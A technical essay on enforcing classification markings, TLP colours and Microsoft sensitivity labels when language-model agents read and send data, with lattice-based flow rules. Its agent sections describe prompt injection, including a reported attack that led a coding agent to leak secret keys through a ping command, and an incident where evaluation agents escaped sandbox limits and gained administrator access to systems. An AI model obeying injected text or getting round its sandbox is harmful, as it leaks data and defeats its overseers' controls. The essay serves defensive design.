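# Enforcing information classification markings when language model agents mediate access

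## Markings, security levels and flow rules, and what an agent changes

Organisations mark information to show how people may share or handle it. A ministry prints SECRET at the top of a page, a company tags a spreadsheet "Finance only", and security teams label the warnings they exchange with Traffic Light Protocol colours. Organisations have relied on people who know the rules, and on software that checks who opens which file, to enforce these markings. Agents now read, write and send some of this information. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading data and acting by calling tools such as a file reader or a mail program.

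Suppose an in-house lawyer asks an agent to summarise a report on a planned acquisition and email the summary to everyone on the project. The report is marked "Finance and Legal only", but the project's mailing list includes an outside consultant. The file server lets the agent open the report because the agent works under the lawyer's account, which has permission to read it. The summary is a new text with no marking, and the mail server sends it because the lawyer is allowed to write to consultants. Both checks work as designed, but the consultant receives the substance of a report restricted to Finance and Legal.

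A marking may limit who can read the source, where its content can go next, and who has the authority to relax either of those limits. File permissions cover reading. The lawyer's agent broke the limit on onward flow, which neither server checked. The same email would have been proper if the head of finance had agreed to release the summary, so authority to relax a limit needs its own rules. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and held that a practical system needs controls on both.

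### Security levels and the two flow rules

The older work on this problem came out of the US military's worry about putting secrets on shared computers. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a MITRE Corporation report, gave the first formal model of a secure system. *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020) restates its definitions in modern form. Every file and every person has a security class, made up of a level from an ordered list (UNCLASSIFIED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET) and a set of categories. The categories are keywords for projects or subjects that a reader must have a need to know. A person's level is called their clearance. One class dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

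Two rules follow. A program may read a file only if the program's class dominates the file's class ("no reading up"). It may write to a file only if the file's class dominates the program's ("no writing down"; Bell and LaPadula's name for this rule is the *-property, read "star-property"). Suppose a program runs at SECRET with the single category ATLAS:

| File's class | Read? | Write? |
|---|---|---|
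| CONFIDENTIAL, {ATLAS} | yes | no |
| SECRET, {ATLAS} | yes | yes |
| SECRET, {BOREAL} | no | no |
| TOP SECRET, {ATLAS} | no | yes |

Writing up, shown in the last row, leaks nothing, but it would let a program with low clearance damage a file it cannot read, so some systems allow a program to write only at its own level.

The ban on writing down, that is, from a higher level to a lower one, has no counterpart in the rules for handling secret paper documents. Cristiá and Rossi explain that it is needed only on a computer, because an operating system can control whether a program gets a file but cannot monitor what the program does with the contents in its own memory. The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) describes how a program that can read a higher file and write to a lower one might copy from the first into the second. The lower file's recorded level would then no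 longer match its contents, and the system would base later access decisions on the wrong level even though it applied its rules correctly.

Controls that leave sharing to a file's owner cannot stop its contents from leaking through copies. Sandhu gives an example in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993). Tom owns a private file that he lets Dick read but not Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file of his own and give Harry access to it. Even if Dick is loyal, a text editor written by Harry can make the copy and grant the access while Dick types. Sandhu's remedy is mandatory access control, in which the system labels programs and files and enforces the flow rules regardless of what an owner permits. If Tom and Dick are at SECRET and Harry is at UNCLASSIFIED, the editor's copy is labelled SECRET and Harry cannot open it. If Harry also had a SECRET clearance, the levels would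 not stop him from reading the copy, because the rules restrict flows only between classes.

The ban on writing down applies to programs and not to people. An official with a SECRET clearance may write an unclassified memo because the organisation trusts the official to leave the secrets out. It does not trust programs in this way, since a program may do things its user never asked for, so the official has to log in at the unclassified level before typing the memo. An agent composes memos as the official does, but it runs as a program. In the acquisition case, the agent inherited the lawyer's right to read and, by default, the trust placed in the lawyer's judgement about what to leave out, although nothing justified extending that trust to the agent. Bell did allow exemptions for trusted programs, but only where someone had demonstrated that the program would not mix information of different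 levels, and mixing sources is most of what an agent does when it writes a summary.

### Combining labels

Software can enforce a marking only after someone turns it into a label, a machine-readable tag attached to the data. Information-flow control means labelling data, carrying the labels through computation, and checking them at every sink, meaning any place where data leaves the system or becomes visible to someone else. It also needs a rule for labelling data that comes from more than one source, which Denning supplied.

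Write A → B if information with label A may flow to a place with label B, and A ⊕ B for the label of anything computed from both. Denning set four conditions:

- There are finitely many labels.
- The relation → is a partial order: every label may flow to itself, permitted flows chain together, and two different labels never flow both ways.
- Some lowest label may flow everywhere, as public information does.
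- A ⊕ B is the least upper bound of A and B. Both may flow to it, and it may flow to any label C that A and B may each flow to.

Labels that meet these conditions form a lattice, and A ⊕ B is the join of A and B, the least restrictive label that satisfies both. Denning derived the conditions from the requirement that flow rules be consistent. For example, if a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it would be inconsistent to forbid copying a directly to c.

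For ordered levels, the join is the higher one, so SECRET joined with CONFIDENTIAL is SECRET. For categories, it is the union, so (TOP SECRET, {ATLAS}) joined with (SECRET, {BOREAL}) is (TOP SECRET, {ATLAS, BOREAL}). Many corporate markings fit better as a reader set, a label that lists who is allowed to see the data. A flow between reader sets is safe if it adds no readers, so R → S holds exactly when S is a subset of R. The join of two reader sets is their intersection. If the acquisition report has the reader set {finance, legal} and a supplier contract has {legal, procurement}, then a text drawn from both has the reader set {legal}. With either kind of label, combining sources can restrict access further but never loosen it.

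Denning also distinguished places with a fixed label from places whose label changes with their contents. Before data flows to a place with a fixed label, the system must check that the join of the sources' labels may flow there. If the label can change, the system raises it instead. In an agent system, the consultant's mailbox has a fixed label, and the agent's working text, which grows as the agent reads, has a changeable one.

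Information can also travel without being copied. In the program fragment "if a = 0 then b := 0", with b starting at some other value, anyone who later looks at b learns whether a was zero, even on runs where the assignment never happens. Denning called this an implicit flow. Suppose the lawyer tells the agent to confirm Friday's meeting room with the consultant if the report recommends going ahead. To a consultant who knows of this arrangement, either the message "Room confirmed" or silence would reveal the recommendation. A filter that searches outgoing mail for the report's text would miss the message, which shares no words with the report, and silence leaves no message to check. Denning's model covers implicit flows like these but not covert channels, such as a program signalling through how heavily it loads the machine.

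### Integrity, noninterference and declassification

Confidentiality labels limit where data may go, while integrity labels record how far to trust it. The security researcher Kenneth Biba gave integrity labels rules that mirror those for confidentiality. In Sandhu's statement of the strict version, a program may read only files whose integrity is equal to or higher than its own, and may write only to files whose integrity is equal to or lower than its own. These rules keep low-integrity information from reaching high-integrity files or programs. Sandhu points out that the mathematics is the same as for confidentiality with the order reversed, so one lattice can hold both labels. Data combined from several sources then takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity found among them.

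These rules restrict operations. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the result the rules should achieve, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Formally, let w be any sequence of commands by users of the system, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every command by group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if, for every w and every user u in H, u sees the same output after w as after P(w). In the acquisition example, finance does not interfere with the consultant if the consultant's inbox would look the same had finance never filed the report. The room confirmation and the emailed summary both fail this test. According to Cristiá and Rossi, the field has regarded noninterference as an improvement on the Bell-LaPadula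 model since about 2000. Noninterference does not cover everything a marking might be meant to prevent. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the case in which someone infers a secret by combining facts they were entitled to see.

Strict noninterference would also make most organisations unworkable, since they routinely release information on purpose. Declassification is an authorised lowering of a confidentiality label. Sandhu describes the usual arrangement, in which secret data may flow to the public through a sanitising process but never directly. This breaks the chaining condition in Denning's lattice, so systems treat it as an exception.

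Researchers disagree about who should have the power to make exceptions. Bell gave it to trusted programs. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to let any component act without limits, and wanted a precise policy for each exception and a proof that the component follows it. Myers (1999), in *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, gave the power to owners, who may each declassify their own data without lifting anyone else's restrictions. For a text drawn from both the acquisition report and the supplier contract, the head of finance could lift finance's restriction but not procurement's. This requires a label that keeps each owner's restriction separate, because the intersection {legal} alone does not record whose rule excluded whom.

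Myers's motivating example resembles the agent problem. A user computes their taxes with a small program downloaded from a stranger. The program must read the user's figures, and once it has, no permission on those figures can stop it from sending them to the stranger.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent works through the lawyer's request in a few steps.

1. Software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. At the start this holds the developer's standing instructions, the lawyer's request and descriptions of the available tools.
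2. The model produces text. The text may include a tool call, a request that the software run a function, such as reading the acquisition report.
3. The software runs the function and adds the result, here the full report, to the context.
4. The model produces its next output from the longer context. This may be another tool call, with a recipient, a subject line and a body for an email.
5. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without calling a tool.

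The model only produces requests, which ordinary software carries out on the file server or mail server. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the set of interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources its "action boundary". Software outside the model can inspect and refuse requests at this boundary.

The model receives instructions and data in its context as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them. A supplier's document might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to send the other files in the folder to an outside address. Harry needed a program, the text editor, to betray Dick, but an attacker can subvert an agent with a paragraph of text.

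*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A prompt hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run the network command "ping" with the keys built into the address. Looking up that address sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping. The definition of a sink therefore has to be broad enough to include address lookups, which few people would think of as a way to send a document. Integrity labels are also relevant to this attack, because once an agent has read a file that an outsider could have written, its later tool calls deserve no more trust than that file.

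### Why model output takes the join of the context

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often trace which inputs reach which outputs. A language model doesn't keep its inputs separate in this way, because it computes each piece of output from all the preceding text. Any part of that text may affect the wording, which facts are included or omitted, or whether the model calls a tool. A sentence that cites only a public web page may be there because a restricted report made that page seem relevant. The model could generate a list of the sources it used, but that list is also model output and open to the same influences.

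According to Sandhu, the traditional approach to a program whose internals are unknown is to assume that information may flow from everything it reads to everything it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches the same conclusion for language models. Carrying labels through a model more precisely is an open problem, and for now the only safe assumption is that an output takes the combined label of all the inputs. If the context holds items with labels L₁ to Lₙ, then every output, including every tool call and its arguments, gets L₁ ⊕ L₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Lₙ. A lower label might be correct in a given case, but someone would have to show that the restricted items did not affect the output.

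Restrictions can build up until they block harmless actions, a problem called label creep. Suppose the lawyer's agent reads the acquisition report, the supplier contract and a public web page. Everything it then writes has the reader set {legal}, so it may not email finance a summary of finance's own report, even if the summary takes nothing from the contract. How much work label creep stops in practice has to be measured.

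### Refusal by the model, or labels outside it

One of two broad strategies for making an agent respect markings is model-side refusal, which relies on the model to notice a marking in its context and decline to disclose the marked information. This needs little extra software, and it can cope with markings written in prose, such as "share only with those who need it to protect their own systems", which no fixed rule captures well. A capable model might also recognise that a summary leaves out everything sensitive, when a rule that joins the source labels would block the summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better-behaved models reduce the number of successful attacks but rejects them as the only barrier. If the model were the only barrier, permission would depend on how it reads an ambiguous sentence. Its behaviour can also vary from run to run, and persistent attackers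 have kept finding inputs that defeat model-based defences.

The alternative is to propagate labels outside the model. Software attaches labels to data as it enters the context, gives each output the join of those labels, and passes every tool call to a policy engine, ordinary software that allows or denies the call by fixed rules. With reader sets, the engine allows the lawyer's email only if every recipient belongs to the reader set of the context. The consultant does not, so the engine blocks the email regardless of whether the model misread the marking, made some other mistake, or followed an injected instruction.

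That assurance holds only if someone labelled the report correctly, the rule captures what the marking was for, and the checks cover every sink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in internal evaluations, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, inside sandboxes that restricted direct network connections. The agents could still reach a shared service for fetching software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they used it to make outside requests, went on to compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

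## Traffic Light Protocol labels in threat-intelligence tools used by agents

Security teams often warn one another about an attack while it is still under way. A warning that spreads too far can alert the attacker or embarrass the victim, so the sender marks it with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. The international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the protocol and published version 2.0 in August 2022. Agents can already search databases of TLP-marked warnings, so the protocol is a practical test of whether software can turn a marking into a label and enforce it.

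### What the colours permit

The standard itself, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four colours and a stricter variant of AMBER.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
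| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under TLP, an organisation is a group whose members share a formal affiliation and follow common policies. Its clients are the people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from it. A community is a looser group with common goals, practices and informal trust, and it can be as broad as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the source of a GREEN warning does not define the community, recipients should assume the source means the cybersecurity community.

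The source may add further restrictions, which recipients must follow. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the colour allows needs the source's explicit permission, so only the source can declassify the information.

FIRST states in TLP 2.0 that the protocol "is not a formal classification scheme" and that it did not design TLP for licensing terms, information handling or encryption rules. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds that TLP is not legally binding. The usual penalty for a breach is losing access to later warnings. Bavaria's state office for information security (LSI) tells municipalities in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2023) that if they pass on marked information without authorization, they will receive only CLEAR material from then on.

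FIRST optimised TLP for human readers and person-to-person sharing. Automated exchanges may also use the colours, but FIRST lets their designers decide how, provided they follow the standard. Anyone who connects an agent to a threat-intelligence database therefore has to work out how the code should handle each colour.

### Translating colours into reader sets

A natural translation maps each colour to a set of permitted readers. Suppose an organisation has two staff, a and b, and one client, k, a furniture retailer that pays it for security monitoring. The community is {a, b, c, d}, where c and d work for other security teams. The organisation receives one AMBER report and one GREEN report, and an agent writes a summary of both.

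- AMBER gives {a, b, k}.
- GREEN gives {a, b, c, d}.
- Their join, the intersection, is {a, b}.

Software that kept only the strictest colour would mark the summary AMBER and allow it to go to k. But k is outside the community, so the source of the GREEN report never agreed to that. The software wrongly assumes that each step from CLEAR to RED only removes permitted readers. AMBER information can go to clients who may be outside the community, while GREEN information can go to peers who are not clients, so neither group of readers includes all of the other.

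CISA's advice to government security staff distinguishes between community members and clients. Staff may pass GREEN information to constituents who belong to the community, and AMBER information to clients who need to know it. Many senders of a GREEN warning would probably not mind a client seeing it, and a source can add a note allowing this, but software should not assume permission without one.

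In this example, AMBER+STRICT happens to describe the join correctly. If c were also a client, AMBER would give {a, b, c, k} and the join would be {a, b, c}. AMBER+STRICT would then exclude c needlessly, while AMBER and GREEN would each include someone who should not see the summary. Similarly, if one RED briefing went to a and b and another went to b and c, only b may read notes that combine them, but a RED label on the notes doesn't identify b as the only permitted reader.

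Who may read a report also depends on who holds it. When an organisation passes an AMBER report to a client, CISA tells it to change the marking to AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the client could pass the report to its own clients, who could do the same, until AMBER meant little more than GREEN. An agent that copied "TLP:AMBER" unchanged into an email to a client would cause this error, because the client's software would apply the label to the client's own staff and clients.

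The meaning of a TLP label also depends on its source. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a membership body for banks and other financial firms, defines AMBER differently from FIRST. It lets a member share an AMBER report with staff who need to know and with service providers who help reduce risks to the member, if a contract binds those providers to confidentiality. It does not mention clients. Suppose an organisation has two staff who need to know, a and b, a client, k, and such a provider, p. AMBER then means {a, b, p} under FS-ISAC's rules and {a, b, k} under FIRST's, so text that combines two AMBER reports can have the join {a, b}. A connector therefore needs to translate each colour into a set of readers when the report arrives, while the sender and its rules can still be identified, and keep that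 set attached to the text.

The colour alone does not convey everything a source intends. AMBER limits sharing to people who need to know, but the label doesn't identify them, and whether someone needs a report depends on their current work. AMBER also allows sharing only to protect the organisation and its clients and prevent further harm. Software could approximate both conditions with staff lists and case assignments, but somebody would have to maintain them.

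TLP restricts who may receive information but barely addresses how they may use it. CISA allows an organisation to use an AMBER+STRICT report to protect outsiders without showing them the document. An agent could therefore block a malicious address on a client's firewall, even though the client might notice the block and infer that a warning existed. Enforcing noninterference would forbid the block, making the label stricter than the TLP marking.

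France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, pairs TLP with the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), which governs how recipients may use information. ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* explains that recipients may use its PAP:AMBER information to detect an attack but not to block one. Changing a firewall rule to block the attack would therefore breach PAP:AMBER, even where TLP permitted it. FIRST's Information Exchange Policy (IEP), a companion to TLP, lets a source set out rules on handling, permitted actions, sharing and licensing as machine-readable data. IEP can express conditions that a TLP colour leaves out, but the recipient's software still needs data identifying the recipient's staff and clients.

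### A filter in front of the model

Two open-source platforms, OpenCTI and MISP, store much of the threat intelligence that security teams exchange. Developers have connected both to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call tools in outside software. The connector that provides those tools is called an MCP server.

Cooper Cyber Coffee publishes an OpenCTI connector that filters by TLP before any data reaches the model. When the model searches for reports about a hacking group, the connector queries OpenCTI, compares the marking on each result with a policy file, and withholds any result the file does not allow. The default file allows only CLEAR and its older name, WHITE, and blocks anything without a marking. A strict mode, on by default, rejects the entire query if any result breaks the policy, so one AMBER report among fifty CLEAR ones could prevent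 the analyst from receiving any of them.

With these defaults, the connector has little need to check what the model writes. Everything it supplies may go to anyone, so a summary combining several results can also be shared with anyone, by any route. This holds only if the CLEAR markings in OpenCTI are right and the agent has no restricted material from elsewhere in its context. The defaults also keep a good deal of intelligence from the analyst, because reports from commercial vendors are often AMBER, as Cooper Cyber Coffee notes.

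An administrator can edit the policy file, and one of the published examples adds GREEN. A summary might then go through these steps:

1. An analyst asks the agent to summarise recent ransomware reports.
2. The connector fetches a GREEN report and a CLEAR one, and the filter passes both.
3. Both reports enter the context, which should now have GREEN's reader set, {a, b, c, d}.
4. The model writes a summary with no label.
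5. The analyst emails the summary to k, or the agent publishes it on a website with another tool.

The filter acts only at step 2. The connector can log that it withheld a report, and it records a data classification for each call, but its described design does not give the summary a reader set or check it at step 5. According to the LSI, TLP limits also apply to extracts, so a summary that repeats the GREEN report's findings is still bound by them. Filtering the input is enough only when everyone who might receive the output may also read everything the filter lets through. Once the policy admits GREEN, the agent also needs a check on outgoing tool calls.

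Another weakness of the policy file is that administrators have to know what the colour names in it mean. Cooper Cyber Coffee's own table swaps two of the protocol's version 2.0 definitions, describing AMBER+STRICT as covering an organisation and its clients, and AMBER as covering participants' organisations. Its description of AMBER matches the wording of version 1.0, which predates AMBER+STRICT. The error does no harm while the filter blocks both labels, but an administrator who relied on the table to choose between them could admit the wrong one.

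### Connectors that pass on the user's access

OpenCTI's *MCP server* describes a connector from the makers of OpenCTI that runs each tool call under the account of the person using the agent, with that person's permissions and access to markings. If the user may not open a RED report in OpenCTI, the agent cannot open it either. However, OpenCTI checks only reading. Once the agent has read an AMBER report, OpenCTI has no control over an email that the agent sends through another service.

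This connector can also write to the database, including creating reports and adding or removing TLP markings. The changes take effect immediately with the user's permissions. An agent could read an AMBER report and save a summary of it as a new report marked CLEAR, or remove the marking from the original. It might do either by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a report. The permissions would stop it only if the user also lacked the right to make that change. OpenCTI describes no rule that a new report must take the most restrictive marking among the reports the agent has read. Later readers would then see CLEAR on material that its source had restricted, which is the kind of wrong label Bell warned about.

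In MISP, TLP is usually a tag on an event, the platform's term for a bundle of related intelligence. A separate distribution setting determines which organisations and connected servers can see the event. In the *MISP Integration Workshop* (2026) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, participants set both when they create an event. If they tag the event tlp:red but choose a broad distribution, MISP controls access according to the distribution setting.

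*MISP MCP Server* (Iklody, 2026) documents the MISP project's official connector, which lets an agent search events by tag and browse the TLP vocabulary. The connector is read-only, so an agent cannot use it to remove a tag. But the documentation describes no check that withholds a result because of its TLP colour. The connector logs in to MISP with a configured key, and the agent can search whatever that key can access.

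misp-workbench's *MCP Server* gives an example query that looks for network indicators with the tag tlp:red. Here a tag that asks people to keep information to themselves also helps an agent to find it. The access controls apply to tools: a token may permit searching attributes or writing reports, for example, but none of the listed permissions refers to a colour. Authentication is off by default, so until an administrator turns it on, anyone who can reach the server over the network can run the search. The same connector can send an indicator, such as an IP address or a file's fingerprint, to enrichment services such as VirusTotal, an online malware-checking service. That makes an apparently harmless lookup a sink. ANSSI permits searches of public databases for information up to PAP:AMBER, but permits submissions to online analysis services that may share the results only up to PAP:GREEN.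 A connector that followed ANSSI's rules would need to know which kind of request each module makes.

ppcvote, in *MISP MCP Server*, identifies the danger directly: a manipulated model might return intelligence above its authorised TLP level. The free connector nevertheless scans MISP's responses for signs of prompt injection and malicious code, and leaves control by colour to a paid product. The scan may stop some attacks, but it would pass an ordinary RED report that contained nothing suspicious.

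Other connectors give agents more control over the markings. One, *misp-mcp*, includes tools to add or remove TLP tags and to publish events to sharing partners. Another connector, also called *misp-mcp*, won't delete, publish or untag an event unless the user explicitly approves. This check would stop an agent from removing a TLP tag without being asked, but the approval comes from the user, and TLP requires permission from the source. The check also doesn't cover a summary that the agent writes elsewhere and never tags.

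### Is the model's provider a recipient?

Most of these connectors can work with a hosted model, which runs on the computers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. With a hosted model, a report leaves the organisation as soon as the agent reads it, before the model produces any output. If the provider counts as a recipient, the call to the model is the first sink, and software must check the label there.

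FIRST, CISA and the national response teams do not appear to have published TLP guidance that settles this question for hosted models. Under FIRST's definitions, a model provider is normally outside the organisation, and it is not a client because it does not receive security services from the organisation. If sending text to the provider counts as sharing, ordinary AMBER does not permit it without the source's agreement.

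The main counterargument is that a model provider might be part of the organisation's equipment, like its email host. FIRST explains how to put a TLP colour in an email's subject line without discussing who runs the mail server, and it would be odd if every AMBER warning in a hosted mailbox broke the protocol. But the comparison depends on what the provider may do with the text. *ChatGPT and large language models*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to find out whether a vendor's researchers or partners can see their data, and when its employees can. The provider looks more like a mail host if its contract tightly limits such access, and like any other reader if the contract lets it reuse the text.

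Existing rules for outside services are the nearest guide, and they disagree.

| Body | May AMBER information go to outside services? |
|---|---|
| CISA | Only with the source's permission, whether or not the service concerns security |
| FS-ISAC | Yes, to providers who help reduce the member's risks and have a contractual duty of confidentiality |
| ANSSI | Yes, to security contractors; to critical suppliers only under a contract that preserves ANSSI's limits |
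| LSI | Those directly responsible for fixing the problem may have it, but no automatic transfer to online providers |

Under CISA's rules, an organisation that treats the provider as an ordinary supplier may send it GREEN information but not AMBER. FS-ISAC's rules may also permit AMBER if the contract is strong enough and the agent's work reduces risk to the member. FS-ISAC's *Framework of an Acceptable Use Policy for External Generative AI* (2023) also treats the risk of data loss from outside AI services as it would for any other third-party system, but it does not mention TLP, so its link to FS-ISAC's TLP rules is an inference.

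ANSSI comes closest to a test for separating hosting from sharing. It allows an organisation to use its own cloud infrastructure for real-time detection with information marked TLP:AMBER and PAP:AMBER if the agreement with the cloud provider gives the organisation exclusive control of its data. ANSSI applies this interpretation only to information it produces. For outside information that carries only a TLP colour, it follows FIRST's definitions.

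The closest precedent for caution comes from the LSI, which tells municipalities to ensure that nothing above CLEAR goes automatically to VirusTotal or other online providers. It also tells them to configure their security software to recognise the TLP keywords and exempt those files from transfer. The LSI's stated concern is that paying customers of such a service could use the uploaded material. A model provider that keeps each customer's text separate would not pose that risk, but the instruction covers online providers generally.

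WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing centre, bars staff from prompting AI tools with sensitive information unless its managing director or chief executive approves an exception (*Responsible and Cautious AI Use Policy*, 2026). It also excludes AI note-takers from its meetings. The policy does not mention TLP, but excluding note-takers is consistent with TLP:RED, which limits information shared at a meeting to those present.

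Cooper Cyber Coffee suggests that a business account with a hosted model may suit AMBER information if the user's organisation approves. That approval may satisfy internal policy, but if the provider is a recipient under FIRST's definitions, only the source can permit sharing with it. CISA lists ways to get that permission: a note on the information that names further permitted recipients, a standing agreement, or a request each time. A source could also state whether recipients may process its reports with a hosted model and on what terms. Until it does, the cautious translation leaves the provider out of AMBER's reader set and blocks the report before it reaches the model.

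An organisation can also run the model itself. CIRCL's *AI Strategy*, adopted in June 2025, commits the Luxembourg team to using local models whenever possible, partly to keep its data confidential. Running the model locally removes the outside provider, but the staff who use it may still have different access rights. Cooper Cyber Coffee's sample policy for local models allows every colour from CLEAR to RED, and its documented settings apply to a whole installation, not to individual analysts. If analysts a and b share an installation whose OpenCTI account can open a RED report meant only for a, the filter will pass that report when b asks for it.

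## Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Its chat window, Copilot Chat, can also search a company's files and mail. Companies can classify those files and emails with sensitivity labels from Microsoft Purview, a data-protection product. Microsoft designed these labels for software to read, unlike TLP, which FIRST wrote for human readers. An administrator creates labels such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Highly Confidential, gives each a priority number, and decides what each one does. A label might add a footer, encrypt the file, or only show its name. Copilot should be one of the easier places to enforce a marking, since Microsoft makes the labels, the assistant and most of the software in between.

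### What Copilot checks before it uses a file

Copilot handles each request with the permissions of the person who made it. If the lawyer in the acquisition example can't open a file, Copilot can't use it to answer the lawyer, whatever the file's label.

If a label encrypts a file, Copilot also checks the usage rights the label grants the user. The user needs both VIEW, which lets them open the file, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy text out of it. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the user has only VIEW, Copilot may link to the file but will not summarise it, and the user can't use Copilot in the app while the file is open. An email sent as "Do Not Forward" withholds EXTRACT, while one sent as "Encrypt-Only" grants it. A company that withholds EXTRACT to stop Copilot from using a file's text also stops those readers from copying it themselves.

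Microsoft lists exceptions to this check. If someone encrypts a file separately from its label and withholds the EXTRACT right, Copilot Chat can still return the file's contents. Copilot in Edge can also draw on an encrypted document in the active tab, unless the company uses data loss prevention in the browser.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive material and blocks actions that might leak it. A DLP rule for Copilot lists labels and bars Copilot from processing files and emails that carry them, even if the user may open and copy those files and emails. In Microsoft's example, a rule stops Copilot from summarising merger documents for anyone outside the deal team. Microsoft says that when a user refers to another file in a prompt, Copilot checks the rule before it retrieves the content. If the check works, the blocked text never enters the model's context, so enforcement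 does not depend on the model's judgement.

A sensitivity label can block Copilot from accessing a file only if the label encrypts the file or appears in a DLP rule. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) warns administrators that a file can be labelled Highly Confidential even when no Copilot rule checks for that label, and compares four ways to block Copilot's access.

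| Control | What it stops | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Copilot extracting the text | Users cannot copy the text either |
| Double Key Encryption | Microsoft opening the file without the company's own key | The company must run a key service |
| DLP rule for Copilot | Copilot processing the content | It has no effect outside Copilot |
| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Teams and Copilot Chat can still use the content, and users lose other features such as text prediction |

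The DLP rule disrupts users least, but Bertram notes that a company on Microsoft's cheaper E3 licence needs an add-on to block labelled files this way.

### How new documents inherit a label

If Copilot drafts a document from a labelled file, the draft needs a label too. In a Microsoft training example, a user asks for a proposal based on a financial analysis labelled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labelled Confidential. Copilot labels the proposal Highly Confidential because it always applies the source label with the highest priority.

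When labels form a single ladder of levels, the highest label is the join. Copilot also takes account of any label already on the destination. If a user drafts into a document labelled General and refers to a Confidential file, the document becomes Confidential, even if the user chose General by hand. A lower label never replaces a higher one. If Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only or the administrator has not made the label available to that user, it does not insert the text, which is also what Denning's rules require.

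The highest-priority label can, however, be less restrictive than the join. Suppose the acquisition report is labelled for finance and legal, and the supplier contract has a higher-priority label for legal and procurement. A document drafted from both inherits the contract's label, so procurement staff can read finance's figures, although the join, {legal}, would exclude them. Microsoft says that a higher priority number "usually" means more restrictive permissions, and inheritance is safe only where that holds for every pair of labels. Separate labels for separate departments can easily break this condition. Software that keeps only the strictest TLP colour has the same flaw.

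The user can also replace an inherited label, or remove it if the company does not make labels mandatory. This lets the user declassify the content without approval from the head of finance, whose report supplied the restriction.

Until mid-2026, files that Copilot generated did not inherit labels. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that a release on 1 July 2026 gave these files the highest label found in the data used. Kusenberg, a consultant, tested this in September with material about a fictional acquisition. After a conversation that Copilot displayed as Highly Confidential, he asked for a Word report, and the file opened in Word with that label although he had never set one. Copilot also wrote that the document had kept its classification, but Kusenberg rightly relies on the label displayed in Word instead, since a model wrote that statement.

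The report contained no real secrets, yet the company treated it almost as strictly as it could. Label propagation should work this way when software cannot judge content, but it can also start label creep. The new feature is less strict than drafting in Word in one respect. If Copilot cannot label a generated file, it notifies the user, who is supposed to classify the file before storing or sharing it.

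### Where Copilot loses the label

Inheritance requires a label on the source that Copilot can read. Microsoft lists several places where this fails:

- A label on a Teams team or SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it. If Copilot summarises messages from a team labelled Confidential, the summary shows no label.
- Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so text from a meeting chat arrives without one.
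- Copilot Chat ignores labels on data that comes from outside sources through plugins and connectors. Most such data has no sensitivity labels, but reports from Power BI, Microsoft's data-analysis product, can have them.
- Copilot cannot read labels that another organisation applied. A supplier's Confidential file may therefore count as unlabelled when a customer's Copilot reads it.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers its body but not its time or recipients, so Copilot can list who is meeting whom without showing the label.

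When a source is encrypted but has no sensitivity label, Copilot checks the source's usage rights. However, a new document based on that source does not automatically receive the same protection.

Channel Agent, a related assistant that answers questions in a shared Teams channel, can reveal a file's content to people who lack rights to it, even when the file is labelled correctly. It checks that the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but it does not check the rights of the other people in the channel, who can also read the answer. A flow check would need to treat the channel as a sink and compare its entire membership with the source's reader set. Microsoft instead warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. As of April 2026, a DLP rule could not keep labelled files away from Channel Agent.

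### Incident CW1226324

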